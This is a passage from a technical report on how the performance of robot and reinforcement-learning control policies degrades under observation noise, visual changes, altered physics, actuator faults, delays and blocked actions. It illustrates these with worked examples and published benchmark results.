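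A network with memory can learn to predict what it temporarily cannot observe. In *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (2026), small networks learned to defend a goal in robot air hockey. When the puck's position was hidden for 400 milliseconds and the visible positions had 5 millimetres of noise, a network with a very simple linear memory saved 98.5% of shots, while one with a gated recurrent unit, a common and more complicated kind of memory, saved 92.9%. A puck sliding over a smooth table is easy to extrapolate, but the same blackout would be a bigger problem for a robot among pedestrians, whose movements are harder to predict.

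An agent can also get through a gap in its observations by continuing with a plan. The long-horizon policy in *Masked Generative Policy for Robotic Control* (2025) drafts its actions for the whole task in advance and keeps executing them while observations are missing, whereas the policies it was compared with hold still. It remained robust when up to 70% of observations were missing. Delicate work, at least, still requires some observations. When Pei and colleagues replayed successful command sequences from the simulator on the real hand without feedback, the hand completed 2 of 60 assemblies, compared with 48 when it had feedback.

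Losing one sensor matters less if others measure much the same thing. Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, trained a controller for a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds hot plasma in a magnetic field. The controller uses 114 magnetic sensors that may fail. In each training episode, each sensor had a 30% chance of being disabled, and the network then received that sensor's average value with no flag to mark it as missing. The controller performed nearly as well as one trained specifically for the set of sensors that were actually broken, and it later ran the real machine. Engineers list the broken sensors before each run, so the real runs don't show what happens when one fails partway through.

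There is little evidence on sensor dropout. *MEMBOT* (2025), which proposes a memory module for gaps in sensor readings, found few studies that focus on dropout. Most others assume steady readings or add synthetic noise, without prolonged outages.

### A moved camera and new colours

A policy that works from camera images receives thousands of numbers, and a change of appearance alters most of them in every frame. As with a bias, the change doesn't average out, because the new colours persist from one image to the next, but its size and direction aren't fixed. The network turns unfamiliar colours into features it has never used, and the resulting action may bear no relation to the task.

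The benchmark of Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *RL-ViGen*, trains each agent in one fixed scene and tests it, without further learning, in altered ones. In one set of tasks a simulated hand opens a door, hammers and handles a pen. Wibowo and colleagues compiled the results by kind of change. These are success rates in percent, each pair giving the milder and the stronger version of the change:

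| Method | Training scene (approximate) | New colours | Moving background and lights | Moved camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VRL3 | 90 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1.2 | 61 / 22 |
| PIE-G | 86 | 65 / 60 | 66 / 56 | 71 / 16 |
| SGQN | 89 | 62 / 32 | 66 / 32 | 73 / 51 |
| SRM | 67 | 59 / 37 | 50 / 34 | 61 / 13 |
| SVEA | 51 | 42 / 23 | 34 / 20 | 42 / 9.9 |

Wibowo and colleagues read the training figures off published learning curves with a digitizing tool and averaged them over the last tenth of training, so the performance losses calculated from them are rough. A "mild" recolouring and a "mild" camera move also aren't measured on the same scale. Neither problem can explain a drop from about 90% to zero.

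The pattern matches the images each method was trained on. VRL3's training images included small random shifts, which resemble a slightly moved camera, but no new colours. Recolouring destroys its performance completely, while a mild camera change leaves 61%. PIE-G processes its images with a network already trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and keeps 60% under a strong recolouring but only 16% when the camera is moved strongly. SGQN does best under that camera change, keeping 51%. Its training picks out the pixels that matter for the decision, which Yuan and colleagues think makes it better at tracking the shape and relative position of objects. They proposed these explanations after seeing the results and did not test them separately, but the explanations fit the numbers well.

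Moving the camera creates a visual offset. Everything in the picture shifts together, so a policy that links positions in the image to arm movements will reach to one side of the door handle. If the picture shows both the hand and the handle, the distance between them changes much less than their positions do, and a policy that relies on this distance can still guide the hand to the handle. This stops working if the new camera angle also distorts that distance or hides the handle.

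A monitor that checks only whether the images look unusual responds to the recolouring in the same way whichever policy is running, but VRL3 loses all of its performance and PIE-G loses about 30%.

Changing the background can be enough to greatly reduce an agent's return. In a set of robot-arm tasks, new background colours alone cut the return of DrQ-v2, an agent with no special protection against visual changes, from about 461 to 48. PIE-G's return fell from about 436 to 305.

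### Weather and new roads

In RL-ViGen, Yuan and colleagues trained driving agents on a simulated highway, then tested them at three levels of difficulty with changes in rain, road wetness and light. The best method, SRM, had a return of about 92 in training and 90, 63 and 45 at the three levels. DrQ-v2 had almost the same return in training but fell to 38, 8.7 and 3.2. SRM randomly removes some of the coarse or fine detail from images during training. Yuan and colleagues credit this for its lead, since rain and darkness change the balance between coarse and fine detail.

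New road layouts hurt performance more. On narrow roads, in tunnels and at roundabouts, SRM scored 13, and the best result of any method was 16. (The training figures again come from digitized curves.) Yuan and colleagues contradict themselves on whether these tests also had heavy rain at sunset or kept the training weather, but SRM scored 63 in the rainy test, so rain is unlikely to be the main cause. In this report's terms, a new layout is a change in the starting situation, since even a driver with perfect vision who has only followed a highway doesn't know how to take a roundabout.

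DrQ, the agent that scored 16, also appears steadiest in relative terms. It lost 58% of its training score, while every other method lost more than 80%, but it had scored only about 38 in training. Yuan and colleagues suspect that it produces much the same actions whatever the image shows, which would explain why changing the view affected it less.

### When observation noise is harmless

According to a common view, ordinary sensor noise hardly matters, because the errors cancel out and the world itself stays as it was. This is true if the noise is independent from step to step and small compared with the differences the policy has to tell apart. It can stay true for larger noise if the policy trained with something similar, provided that it didn't learn to neglect the sensor in the process. (Errors that someone chooses in order to do damage, like the illusory attacks mentioned earlier, are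 another matter.)

Policies trained on clean readings can perform much worse when the readings become noisy. In the experiments of Gu and colleagues, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduced a simulated running robot's return by 84%. Rodić (2025), in *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Proximal Policy Optimization to Test-Time Corruptions*, compared policies trained with and without noise, and with and without memory, on two simulated tasks. One was to balance a pole on a cart for up to 500 steps. The standard policy scored nearly 500 with clean readings and about 160 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5. The lower score is still surprisingly good in one way, since 0.5 radians is 29 degrees and an episode ends as soon as the pole tilts by 12 degrees. The feedback loop evidently cancels a lot of the noise, but not enough for the policy to balance the pole for all 500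 steps.

In the other task, highway driving, the standard policy's score fell from about 30 to 10 at the same noise level, while a policy trained with noise still scored more than 18.

Memory helped only when the noise was strong. On the pole task, it lowered the score by 229 points with clean readings and raised it by 132 at the highest noise level, and the driving task showed the same pattern. However, each agent trained for only 100,000 steps, and networks with memory tend to need more, so incomplete training may explain part of the loss. In Pei and colleagues' assembly tasks, where the noise was present from the start and the hand often hid the parts, a recurrent memory did better than a stack of the last eight observations.

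An agent's memory can also preserve an error. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) added noise to a single frame in recordings of simple video games and recomputed what trained agents would do afterwards. The noisy frame could stay in an agent's memory and change its choices much later. Because the test used recordings, it did not measure how many points the agents would have lost through these changes.

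Training with noise can itself do harm. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an earlier result that even low observation noise does far more harm during training than in testing alone, and finds that mild noise impairs learning in simulated running and walking. But small noise can be harmless even during training. In *Quantifying First-Order Markov Violations in Noisy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), noise with a variance of 0.02 often left returns near normal, while variances of 1 or 2 caused large drops, especially when the noise affected critical angles or speeds.

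Malili's diffusion policies are the clearest example of noise training making a policy worse when its readings are accurate. Tested with perfect readings, their success at picking up the can fell from 100% without training noise to 88, 76, 65, 38 and 22% with 6, 9, 12, 18 and 24 millimetres of it. Even with 12 millimetres of noise in the test, no group of diffusion policies trained with noise did better on average than those trained without it. The policies trained without noise already average over several readings, probably because they carry out eight actions for each reading they take. Noise training did improve a simpler kind of network on the nut task, by 17 to 30 percentage points. These results come from simulation, with two trained copies of each policy.

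Training can also make a policy less dependent on its sensors without adding noise. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave simulated robots an extra reward for predictable movement. The robots settled into regular gaits, which need fewer corrections from step to step. Across eight tasks, they scored higher under observation noise than robots trained by four other methods. They also scored higher than most of those methods without noise. Because the paper compares absolute scores instead of how far each score fell when noise was added, some of their lead under noise comes from better walking overall.

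## Changes in how the world responds

An agent can read its sensors correctly and issue the same commands as in training, yet end up in a different state because its load is heavier, the floor is slicker or a gust is blowing. Its policy usually doesn't receive the new mass or friction as an input, only the effects in its next observations. The danger depends largely on how far the policy can correct those effects through feedback.

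### A pole with a heavier ball

Picture the cart-pole task without the cart: a light rod, 50 centimetres long, stands on a motorized hinge with a one-kilogram ball on top. A steady wind pushes the ball with 0.4 newtons. The policy measures the lean θ and its rate of change, and applies a restoring torque of k times the lean plus d times the rate, with k = 10 newton-metres per radian and d = 3. A neural network computes something more complicated, but near the upright position a smooth one behaves much like this rule. For small angles the pole moves according to

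$$m l^2\,\ddot\theta=(m g l-k)\,\theta-d\,\dot\theta+w$$

where m is the ball's mass, l the length of the rod, g gravity and w the wind's torque, here 0.2 newton-metres. Gravity pulls the pole further over in proportion to its lean, and the motor pushes it back in proportion to the same lean. As long as the motor's share is larger, the pole settles at

$$\theta=\frac{w}{k-mgl}$$

With the one-kilogram ball, mgl is 4.9 and the pole leans by 2.2 degrees. With a 1.5-kilogram ball, the pole leans further, the motor applies more torque in response, and the pole settles at 4.3 degrees. The policy needs no measurement of the mass to do this.

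Suppose the policy earns one point per step, at fifty steps a second for twenty seconds, and the episode ends if the lean passes 12 degrees:

| Mass of the ball | Lean after settling | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 kg | 2.2° | 1,000 |
| 1.5 kg | 4.3° | 1,000 |
| 1.8 kg | 9.8° | 1,000 |
| 1.9 kg | falls | about 270 |
| 2.0 kg | falls | about 180 |
| 2.5 kg | falls | about 100 |

The first 800 grams of extra mass don't reduce the return, but the next 100 reduce it by almost three quarters. The margin k − mgl shrinks before that drop, from 5.1 at the training mass to 1.2 at 1.8 kilograms. The return stays the same over this range because the reward depends only on whether the pole is still up. As the margin shrinks, though, the pole leans further and takes about five times as long to recover from a nudge. Above 2.04 kilograms the margin is negative, and the pole falls even without wind.

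Two changes that are harmless separately can use up the margin together. A wind three times as strong produces a lean of 6.7 degrees with the original ball, but with the 1.5-kilogram ball it produces 13 degrees and the pole falls. An engineer who varied mass and wind one at a time would have missed this failure.

### Sweeps of one parameter

Experiments with trained agents show a similar pattern. In *Fast Plasticity Recalibrates a Frozen World Model* (2026), a simulated two-legged walker has to cope with weaker motors. This is strictly an action change, but it uses up the same margin as a heavier body. *RoboAda* (2026) includes a test of Cosmos Policy, a large pretrained policy for robot arms, in which objects on a table look the same but become much heavier. *MOBODY* (2025) gives scores for a four-legged "ant" on ground with more or less friction. The ant was trained with IQL, an algorithm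 that learns from recordings.

| Agent | Parameter, relative to normal | Result at each level |
|---|---|---|
| Walker (return) | motor strength 1.00, 0.85, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 | 984, 983, 960, 708, 265 |
| Cosmos Policy (success) | object mass 1, 100, 200 | 98.8%, 58.0%, 36.8% |
| Ant (normalized score) | ground friction 0.1, 0.5, 2, 5 | 55.6, 59.3, 19.8, 7.8 |

The walker loses 2.5% of its return when its motors lose 30% of their strength. Losing the next tenth of their strength lowers the return by about 250 points, and losing the tenth after that lowers it by about 440. The drop is less abrupt than the pole's, probably because the figures average over many runs, and the walker falls sooner in some than in others.

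Cosmos Policy still succeeds more than half the time with objects a hundred times their normal mass. Few robots will encounter a change that large, so object mass looks like a minor danger for this policy. When heavy objects did cause trouble, lag may have been the reason. *RoboAda* illustrates two episodes in which the frozen policy plans the right route but its commands don't carry it out in time.

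The ant scores in *MOBODY* come from agents trained on recordings to work under shifted physics, so they don't show what happens to a policy that was not prepared for the new friction. The paper's proposed method also does worst with high friction, though its score drops less, to 47 at twice the normal friction and 31 at five times.

How much added mass harms a robot depends on its body. With a torso 30% heavier, the walker in *Fast Plasticity Recalibrates a Frozen World Model* still scored 985, while the return of a one-legged hopper, which has no other leg to catch itself with, dropped substantially, to 243. In *Feedback-Modulated Harmonic Policies for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026), a real four-legged robot carried loads of 2.5, 3.8 and 5.9 kilograms at commanded speeds of up to two metres per second without falling in any of its six runs. Its training covered only about 1.7 kilograms of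 added mass.

A load's position can matter more than its weight. In *Dynamic Adaptive Legged Locomotion Policy via Decoupling Reaction Force Control* (2025), a robot carried 2.5 kilograms away from its centre line. The load pulled its body to one side, and without a controller that adapted online, the robot gradually veered left. A robot trained with balanced loads may never have practised correcting for a sideways pull, whereas extra weight in the middle mostly requires its legs to do more of what they already do.

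Some policies can still work when the system they control is weakened. The policy in *Learning Robust Control Policies for Inverted Pose on Miniature Blimp Robots* (2026) turned a small blimp upside down in every test that altered three parameters at once, and low motor gain only made the manoeuvre slower. Delay is more dangerous for a walking robot, which may already be falling by the time it takes a late step.

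The outcome measure also affects which parameters look harmless. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a pretrained robot policy on inserting a battery into a computer mouse. The policy kept 95% of its normal performance under the largest change in gravity, but they measured performance by how closely the joints followed a recorded demonstration. Stiff joint control can keep that score high, and the score doesn't measure whether the battery went in.

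Chen and colleagues also combined changes in two tests. One altered friction, mass and motor strength for a simulated hopper and added pushes, noisy torques and delayed commands. The other applied a different mixture to an arm that pushes objects. In both, the strongest online and offline methods from the main comparison fell below half their normal scores, and the combined changes lowered scores more than any single change did.

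A related problem affected a learned controller for stunt driving, which its designers had refined at a single operating point. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) reports that its success rate was 90% in the original tests and 18.7% when the starting states, weather and threshold settings varied. A stricter definition of success then lowered the rate to 16.9%. We can't tell from these figures how much of the loss is due to physics, because the worst weather condition also had a different initial speed.

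### Why the direction matters

The pole tolerates 84% more mass before it falls, but it can lose almost 90% of its mass before anything goes wrong. The lower limit exists because the motor holds each command for a fiftieth of a second. With a ball of 120 grams, a torque meant to slow the pole lasts long enough to reverse its velocity completely. With an even lighter ball, each swing is larger than the one before. The upper and lower limits have different causes, so they need not be equally far from the training value. A test at plus and minus 20% can't reveal this asymmetry.

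Whether higher or lower friction is more dangerous depends on the agent's body. The ant's score barely dropped when friction was halved, but it lost most of its score when friction doubled, perhaps because its gait lets the feet slide. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment* (Stanton, Fakoor and colleagues, 2021) showed the opposite danger in a hopper trained with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm. The hopper earned a high return in training but did badly when friction was reduced. It has only one foot, so if that foot slips as it pushes off, there is no other to take the weight.

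Slippery ground is also a problem for real robots. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) reports a test in which researchers sent a robot across wet vinyl ten times with each of two policies. The robot fell three times with the policy trained at a single friction value and never with the one trained on a range of values. The difference is in the expected direction, but if the two policies were equally good, all three falls would still happen with the first one about one time in ten.

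Friction figures from different simulators are hard to compare. The simulator in *PRISM* (2026) averages the friction of the ground and the robot. If both start at 0.6 and the ground's value halves, the effective friction drops only to 0.45, so a policy said to survive "half the friction" there has survived a reduction of only a quarter.

Lower gravity can both help and hurt a walking robot. On the Moon, gravity is 1.62 metres per second squared instead of 9.81, so a fall takes about two and a half times as long and the robot has more time to react. But the robot also weighs less, so its feet have less grip. At a friction coefficient of 0.6, they can accelerate it along level ground at up to 5.9 metres per second squared on Earth, but only 1.0 on the Moon, before they slip. A policy that pushes off as it did on Earth may therefore lose its footing.

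The humanoids in *Do Earth-Trained Humanoid Controllers Walk on the Moon?* (2026) can observe the direction of gravity but not its strength. Policies trained under both levels of gravity must infer the strength from their recent history. A policy that has no memory, or that was trained under constant gravity, is unlikely to be able to do this.

Stanton and colleagues use a change in the robot's mass as a stand-in for a change in gravity. For the pole, this gives the right stability limit, which depends only on the product of mass and gravity, but the wrong falling speed, because a heavier ball also has more inertia.

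### Rare states with high stakes

A sweep usually changes a parameter everywhere, whereas a real change may affect a single spot. Suppose the robot in the yard takes 1,000 steps per crossing, five of them on a metal drain cover, and the cover freezes. The average friction over the crossing falls by less than half a percent. But if each step on the cover carries a 10% risk of a fall, about 41% of crossings end in a fall there. In the simulation lemma's terms, the robot rarely visits the changed states, but the transition probabilities there change a lot and a fall greatly reduces the return.

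If the yard instead gets slightly slicker all over, adding a one-in-ten-thousand risk of falling to every step, the robot falls in an extra 9.5% of crossings. A surveyor measuring average friction would probably rank the two cases in the opposite order.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, helps to bound such harm. At level α, it is the average return over the worst share α of episodes. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025) uses an equivalent definition, in which CVaR is the lowest average return that reweighting the episodes can produce if none becomes more than 1/α times as likely. So if a change makes no episode more than twenty times as likely, the average return can't fall below the average of the worst 5% of episodes under the old conditions.

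The frosty ledge from the discussion of harm fits this exactly, because frost made a fall twenty times as likely at each step. Under normal conditions, one attempt in fifty ended in a fall, and those attempts held nearly all the information about the danger. The worst 5% of normal attempts include all the falls and some successes, and their average return is −33.6. The actual return on frost was −26.6, close to that floor.

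Foffano and colleagues therefore train their agent on deliberately bad episodes that a generative model produces. But the floor covers only episodes that could already happen under the old conditions. If ice sends the robot into a ditch it could never have reached before, no reweighting of old episodes includes the ditch.

### Constant, sudden, cyclic and drifting changes

A parameter can reach the same value in several ways. Suppose dust adds ten grams a day to the ball on the pole. The return stays at 1,000 for twelve weeks. On day 85, when the ball weighs about 1.85 kilograms, the pole falls in every full-length episode. The ball gained no more mass that day than on any earlier day, so someone looking for a cause on that day would find nothing unusual.

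The pole falls only if the parameter passes the limit and stays there long enough. If a technician cleans the ball every month, its mass never rises above 1.3 kilograms and the pole never falls. A constant load of 1.5 kilograms is also harmless, even though it is higher than the cleaned ball's average. But if someone clips a 900-gram camera to the ball, the pole falls within six seconds. A two-kilogram ball needs about three seconds to pull the pole over from its usual lean, so a load that lasts one second does no damage.

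Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues built schedules of this sort into a test suite in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020). A physical parameter can stay constant, wander at random, drift in one direction until it reaches a limit, or take a new random value each time. In the cyclic schedule, it drifts to the limit and then jumps back, like equipment that wears out until someone repairs it. In the "saw wave" schedule, it alternately drifts up and down. The value changes only between episodes, and in their experiments it changed every one to a hundred episodes.

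The experiments tested finished policies with different values for settings such as the length of a cart-pole's pole, the friction under a walker's feet and the damping in its joints, but each value stayed fixed during a test. In many cases the policy failed completely. The cyclic and random schedules were used only in training, where wider ranges slowed learning. The suite therefore provides ways to specify drift, but these experiments provide little evidence about how drift harms a policy that has stopped learning.

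Chen and colleagues apply schedules to frozen policies. Their hopper's motors run at 80% strength throughout an episode, weaken gradually to 80%, or swing between 80% and 120%. But an episode lasts only eight seconds, while a real gearbox wears over months. The gearbox's condition is practically constant within any one episode, and the danger comes from its slow approach to a limit over thousands of episodes. For a policy without memory, drift that slow is just a series of constant changes, each slightly larger than the last. The drift itself adds no harm, but it gives people time to get used to a system whose margin is disappearing.

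Wear can change friction in either direction. Stanton and colleagues think of lower friction as contacts worn smooth, while a joint that loses its lubricant has more friction. Dry friction in a joint can make an arm stop short of its target, because the motor pushes less as the error shrinks and eventually can't overcome the friction. Dry friction of 0.1 newton-metres on the pole's hinge could leave the rod stuck up to 1.1 degrees from where it should settle. At 1.1 degrees, the tip is a centimetre off, which doesn't matter for balancing but is too much for putting a peg in a hole.

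In the peg-insertion tests of *APEX* (2026), a simulated arm replays an expert's movements with fixed controller settings while its joint friction rises in six steps. Direct replay gets substantially worse, but a method that corrects the commands as it goes keeps the tracking error from growing. Higher inertia in the motors' rotors causes a different kind of failure, so a controller stiff enough to overcome friction may not be safe against other kinds of wear.

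A policy can also succeed in a way that makes wear more likely. Chen and colleagues had a simulated arm open a drawer with friction, mass, damping and delay outside the training ranges. Two policies each opened it in 99.6% of episodes, but one stayed within the allowed amount of strain against the arm's joint limits 84% of the time, and the other never did. On a real arm, the second policy would probably wear out the joints sooner and then have to work with the worn joints.

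## Changes in the actions: noise, faults, delay and altered action sets

A policy's commands pass through cables, motor electronics and motors, any of which can alter them. The policy may compute the right torque, but the joint may deliver a different one, deliver the right one too late or not move at all.

### Noise and offsets in the motors

In the small tilt loop from the section on observations, a sensor error of e degrees makes the motors push 0.7e degrees too far. A faulty motor that pushes too far by the same amount moves the robot in exactly the same way:

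$$x_{t+1}=0.5\,x_t+n_t$$

where n is the motor's error in degrees of tilt. A constant error therefore builds up to twice its size.

The two faults can do equal harm, but the motor fault is easier to detect. The sensor with a two-degree bias left the robot leaning by 2.8 degrees but showed a lean of only 0.8. A motor that pushes 1.4 degrees too far at every step causes the same lean, and a working sensor shows the full 2.8 degrees. A monitor with a model of the control loop can also predict each reading from the previous one. Once the lean has settled, its predictions are off by 0.4 degrees per step with the faulty sensor and by 1.4 with the faulty motor. If a random push with a standard deviation of one degree disturbs the robot at every step, the ideal sequential test with a 1% limit on false alarms takes about 58 steps to detect the sensor fault and 5 for the motor fault.

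### An occasional wrong action

Some disturbances replace a command altogether, for instance when someone shoves the robot. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, describe this case with a probability α. At each step, the environment carries out the agent's action with probability 1 − α, and otherwise an action from an adversary:

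$$\pi_{mix}(a\mid s)=(1-\alpha)\,\pi(a\mid s)+\alpha\,\bar\pi(a\mid s)$$

Here π is the agent's policy and π̄ the adversary's. The robust value of π is its expected return against the most damaging π̄.

Suppose a robot walks ten steps along the edge of a roof. Every step takes it forward, and it can also veer left or right. The adversary controls each step with probability α = 0.1 and always veers towards the drop, so the robot arrives with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Another route, one stride further from the edge, takes 12 steps. The robot falls from it only if the adversary controls two steps in a row, because otherwise the policy veers back on its next step, so the robot arrives about 90% of the time. A policy trained with perfect motors takes the edge route because it is two steps shorter.

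If the substituted action is random rather than hostile, with left, straight and right equally likely, only a third of the substitutions are fatal, and the robot survives the edge route 71% of the time. In both cases, the harm depends mostly on how often the policy visits places where a single wrong action can't be undone.

Tessler and colleagues also define a version in which the environment carries out (1 − α)a + αā, a blend of the agent's action a and the adversary's action ā. They compare substitution to a sudden push and blending to a constant force, such as extra weight. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) instead adds an error of limited size to each action.

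To test both versions, Tessler and colleagues trained simulated robots against an adversary and then replaced a growing share of the robots' actions with random ones. Both versions beat standard training in most tasks. They often beat it even when no actions were replaced, so robustness doesn't fully explain their lead. Training with substitution did worse than standard training on balancing a pole. The researchers had tuned its settings on a hopping robot, and they suspect that a strong adversary prevents the agent from learning to balance.

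### Stuck and weakened joints

Most actuator faults persist, so the policy faces the same error at every step. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) models a weak motor by multiplying its command by a "health" between 0 and 1. *FT-WBC* (2026) models a locked joint by keeping the command within 0.05 radians (about three degrees) of a fixed angle. A knee with a dead motor gives way under a walking robot's weight, while a locked knee stays stiff.

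A single joint can be enough to ruin a task. Khoshnazar, Dehghani Tezerjani and colleagues (2026), in *CAPABLE*, tested a frozen vision-language-action policy, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The simulated arm has seven joints, and they impaired the same one in different ways across 28 tasks:

| Condition of the joint | Success |
|---|---|
| Healthy | 91.4% |
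| Locks partway through the task | 50.4% |
| Extra damping | 45.8% |
| Reduced strength | 44.2% |
| Extra friction | 40.6% |
| Restricted range | 32.7% |
| Locked from the start | 24.8% |

The arm never succeeded at 16 of the 28 tasks when the joint was locked from the start. The average loss may be understated, because the researchers had kept only tasks that the arm could sometimes complete with some other joint locked.

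Khoshnazar and colleagues recovered much of this loss by adding a small learned correction to the frozen policy's commands, which raised success with the locked joint to 59.3%. The damaged arm could therefore still do many of the tasks it had failed. The correction uses the last 16 steps of commands and responses, which show how far each joint moves when commanded. A monitor could use the same record to detect the fault.

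Some faults do harm without causing a visible accident. In *Residual Fault Adaptation for Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation Under Runtime Joint Faults*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot hand to turn a cube with its fingers, then disturbed the commands to one of its 16 joints. They used six faults: a lock, a restricted range, dropped commands, a weak response, a delay and a constant offset. Overall success fell from 97.5% to 87.7%, but the hand dropped the cube no more often with faults (1.6% of trials) than without (1.9%). In nearly all the extra failures, it held the cube but hardly turned it, so an alarm triggered by drops would have missed them.

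The effects also varied widely around the average, depending on the finger. An offset on the index finger cut success by 51.8 percentage points, and a restricted range on the same finger cut it by 37.0. Several other combinations of fault and finger had much smaller effects. The offsets were large, at 32 to 37 degrees.

Training with faults may not solve the problem. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, it raised success under faults only from 87.7% to 88.0%. Zhang and colleagues found something similar for Cassie, a two-legged robot, on flat ground with weakened joints. Its return was 14.9 after normal training, 16.9 after training with weakened joints, and 52.1 when the policy also received an estimate of each joint's health. Without such an estimate, a policy has to use the same movements whichever joint is weak, unless it can work out the fault from its observations. Zhang and colleagues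 don't give returns for healthy robots, so the loss caused by the faults is unknown.

### Late readings and late commands

A correct command can do harm if it arrives too late. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) distinguishes delays in observing the state, computing an action and carrying it out. According to *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), observation delays and action delays are equivalent, and their effects add up.

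Suppose readings take two steps to reach the policy and commands take one step to reach the motors. The motors' push at step 10 then comes from a command the policy issued at step 9, based on a reading taken at step 7. If readings take one step and commands take two, the push at step 10 still depends on the robot's tilt at step 7, so the robot moves in the same way. The log of readings and commands is also the same apart from a shift in time. A monitor can therefore detect the total delay, but it needs time stamps from the sensors or motors to find how the delay is split between readings and commands.

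Dulac-Arnold and colleagues found that delays of up to 20 steps in observations and in actions had similar effects on simulated robots. Delaying the reward had much less effect, and performance dropped significantly only when the delay reached about 100 steps. The agents trained under these delays, so the results show how well an agent can learn to cope with a delay, not how a sudden delay affects a frozen policy.

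To cope with delay, a policy needs a memory of its recent commands. Suppose a robot leans and the policy sends a correction. The next reading still shows the lean, because the correction hasn't taken effect yet. A policy that uses only this reading sends a second correction, and the robot overshoots.

The standard remedy is to add the commands that are still on their way to the description of the state. In *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021), the new state is

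$$x_t=(s_t,\,a_t^{-1},\dots,a_t^{-m})$$

where m is the delay in steps and the a's are the pending actions. *Delay-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2020) proves that the delayed problem then becomes an ordinary one without delay. But the number of states grows quickly. With 25 possible actions and a delay of three steps, there are 25³, or 15,625, times as many.

### How delay makes a good correction harmful

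With a delay of d steps, the tilt loop becomes

$$x_{t+1}=1.2\,x_t-0.7\,x_{t-d}$$

Suppose something nudges an upright robot to a lean of one degree:

| Step | No delay | One step late | Two steps late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00° | 1.00° | 1.00° |
| 1 | 0.50° | 1.20° | 1.20° |
| 2 | 0.25° | 0.74° | 1.44° |
| 4 | 0.06° | −0.46° | 0.39° |
| 8 | 0.00° | 0.21° | −1.92° |
| 13 | 0.00° | −0.14° | 2.78° |

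The robot sways but recovers when the delay is one step. With a two-step delay, the motors keep correcting for a lean that has already changed, and the swings grow by about 6% per step until the robot falls.

Without delay, any correction strength between 0.2 and 2.2 keeps the robot upright. One step of delay lowers the upper limit to 1.0, and two steps lower it to 0.57, which makes the robot's strength of 0.7 too high. A robot whose motors have lost half their strength would stay upright with the two-step delay, because its correction strength is only 0.35.

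A policy that remembers its commands can keep the full strength. It calculates the present tilt from the old reading and the two pushes u since then:

$$\hat x_t=1.2^2\,x_{t-2}+1.2\,u_{t-2}+u_{t-1}$$

The lean still grows to 1.44 degrees before the first correction arrives, but it then halves at every step. This calculation can't include random pushes that happened after the last available reading. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) notes that, in theory, a constant delay doesn't reduce performance if the world is fully predictable. In its experiments with trained agents, longer delays reduced performance more noticeably when the actions were noisy. A frozen policy that never met a delay in training is unlikely to have learned this calculation, even if it has a memory.

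### Delays in milliseconds

How much a delay matters depends on how fast the system moves. If nothing holds up a pole with its weight at the tip, its lean grows during a delay of τ seconds by a factor of about

$$e^{\tau\sqrt{g/l}}$$

where l is the pole's length and g is gravity. In 40 milliseconds, the lean of a two-metre pole grows by 9%, that of a 50-centimetre pole by 19%, and that of a five-centimetre pole by 75%.

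*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a real robot that receives ten commands a second. It moved smoothly with a total delay of about 40 milliseconds, although its training hadn't included random delays. When the researchers increased the network's computation time from 5 to 60 milliseconds, bringing the total delay to about 95, the robot became jittery and performed substantially worse.

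*VLALagBench* (2026) tests robot policies on moving targets. At 0.1 metres per second, a target moves two centimetres during a delay of 200 milliseconds. In one task, a policy called π0.5 succeeded 48.5% of the time when the robot stopped to wait for each new set of commands, and 81.5% when it kept moving while waiting. Another policy improved from 57% to 92%. Delay didn't cause every failure in the benchmark, because changing the targets' starting positions reduced success even when there was no delay and the targets barely moved.

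Stopping can also be the better choice. In *Homeward* (2026), frozen policies lost 15 to 48 percentage points when they acted on observations that were 250 milliseconds old. These policies plan several movements at once. If the robot keeps moving while the policy works from an old image, the new plan starts from where the robot used to be and repeats movements it has already made. In tests of the paper's own method with a drifting camera, pausing for the same 250 milliseconds lowered success by at most 3.3 points. Pausing does little harm if the objects stay put, but it lets a moving target get away.

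Slow tasks can tolerate even longer delays in a single joint. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, delays of 0.4 to 0.8 seconds lowered performance by less than 37 points, whichever finger was delayed. The cube had to turn at only five degrees per second for a trial to count as a success.

A delay is detectable only while the commands are changing. If a command arrives one step late, the motors carry out the previous one, and the error is the difference between the two. When a robot stands still with constant torques, that difference is zero, so the delay is undetectable and does no harm until something disturbs the robot's balance.

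### Blocked actions

Many agents choose from a list of actions. If that list changes, for example because a button breaks or a hospital runs out of a drug, the policy's commands may no longer have their intended meaning.

In *ICU-Sepsis*, Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) simulate the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They built the simulation from the records of about 17,000 patients and don't intend it to guide real care. It has 716 patient states and 25 actions, each a combination of doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The reward is 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise, so the expected return is the survival rate. The best possible policy achieves 0.88, while a random policy and one estimated from the doctors' choices both achieve 0.78.

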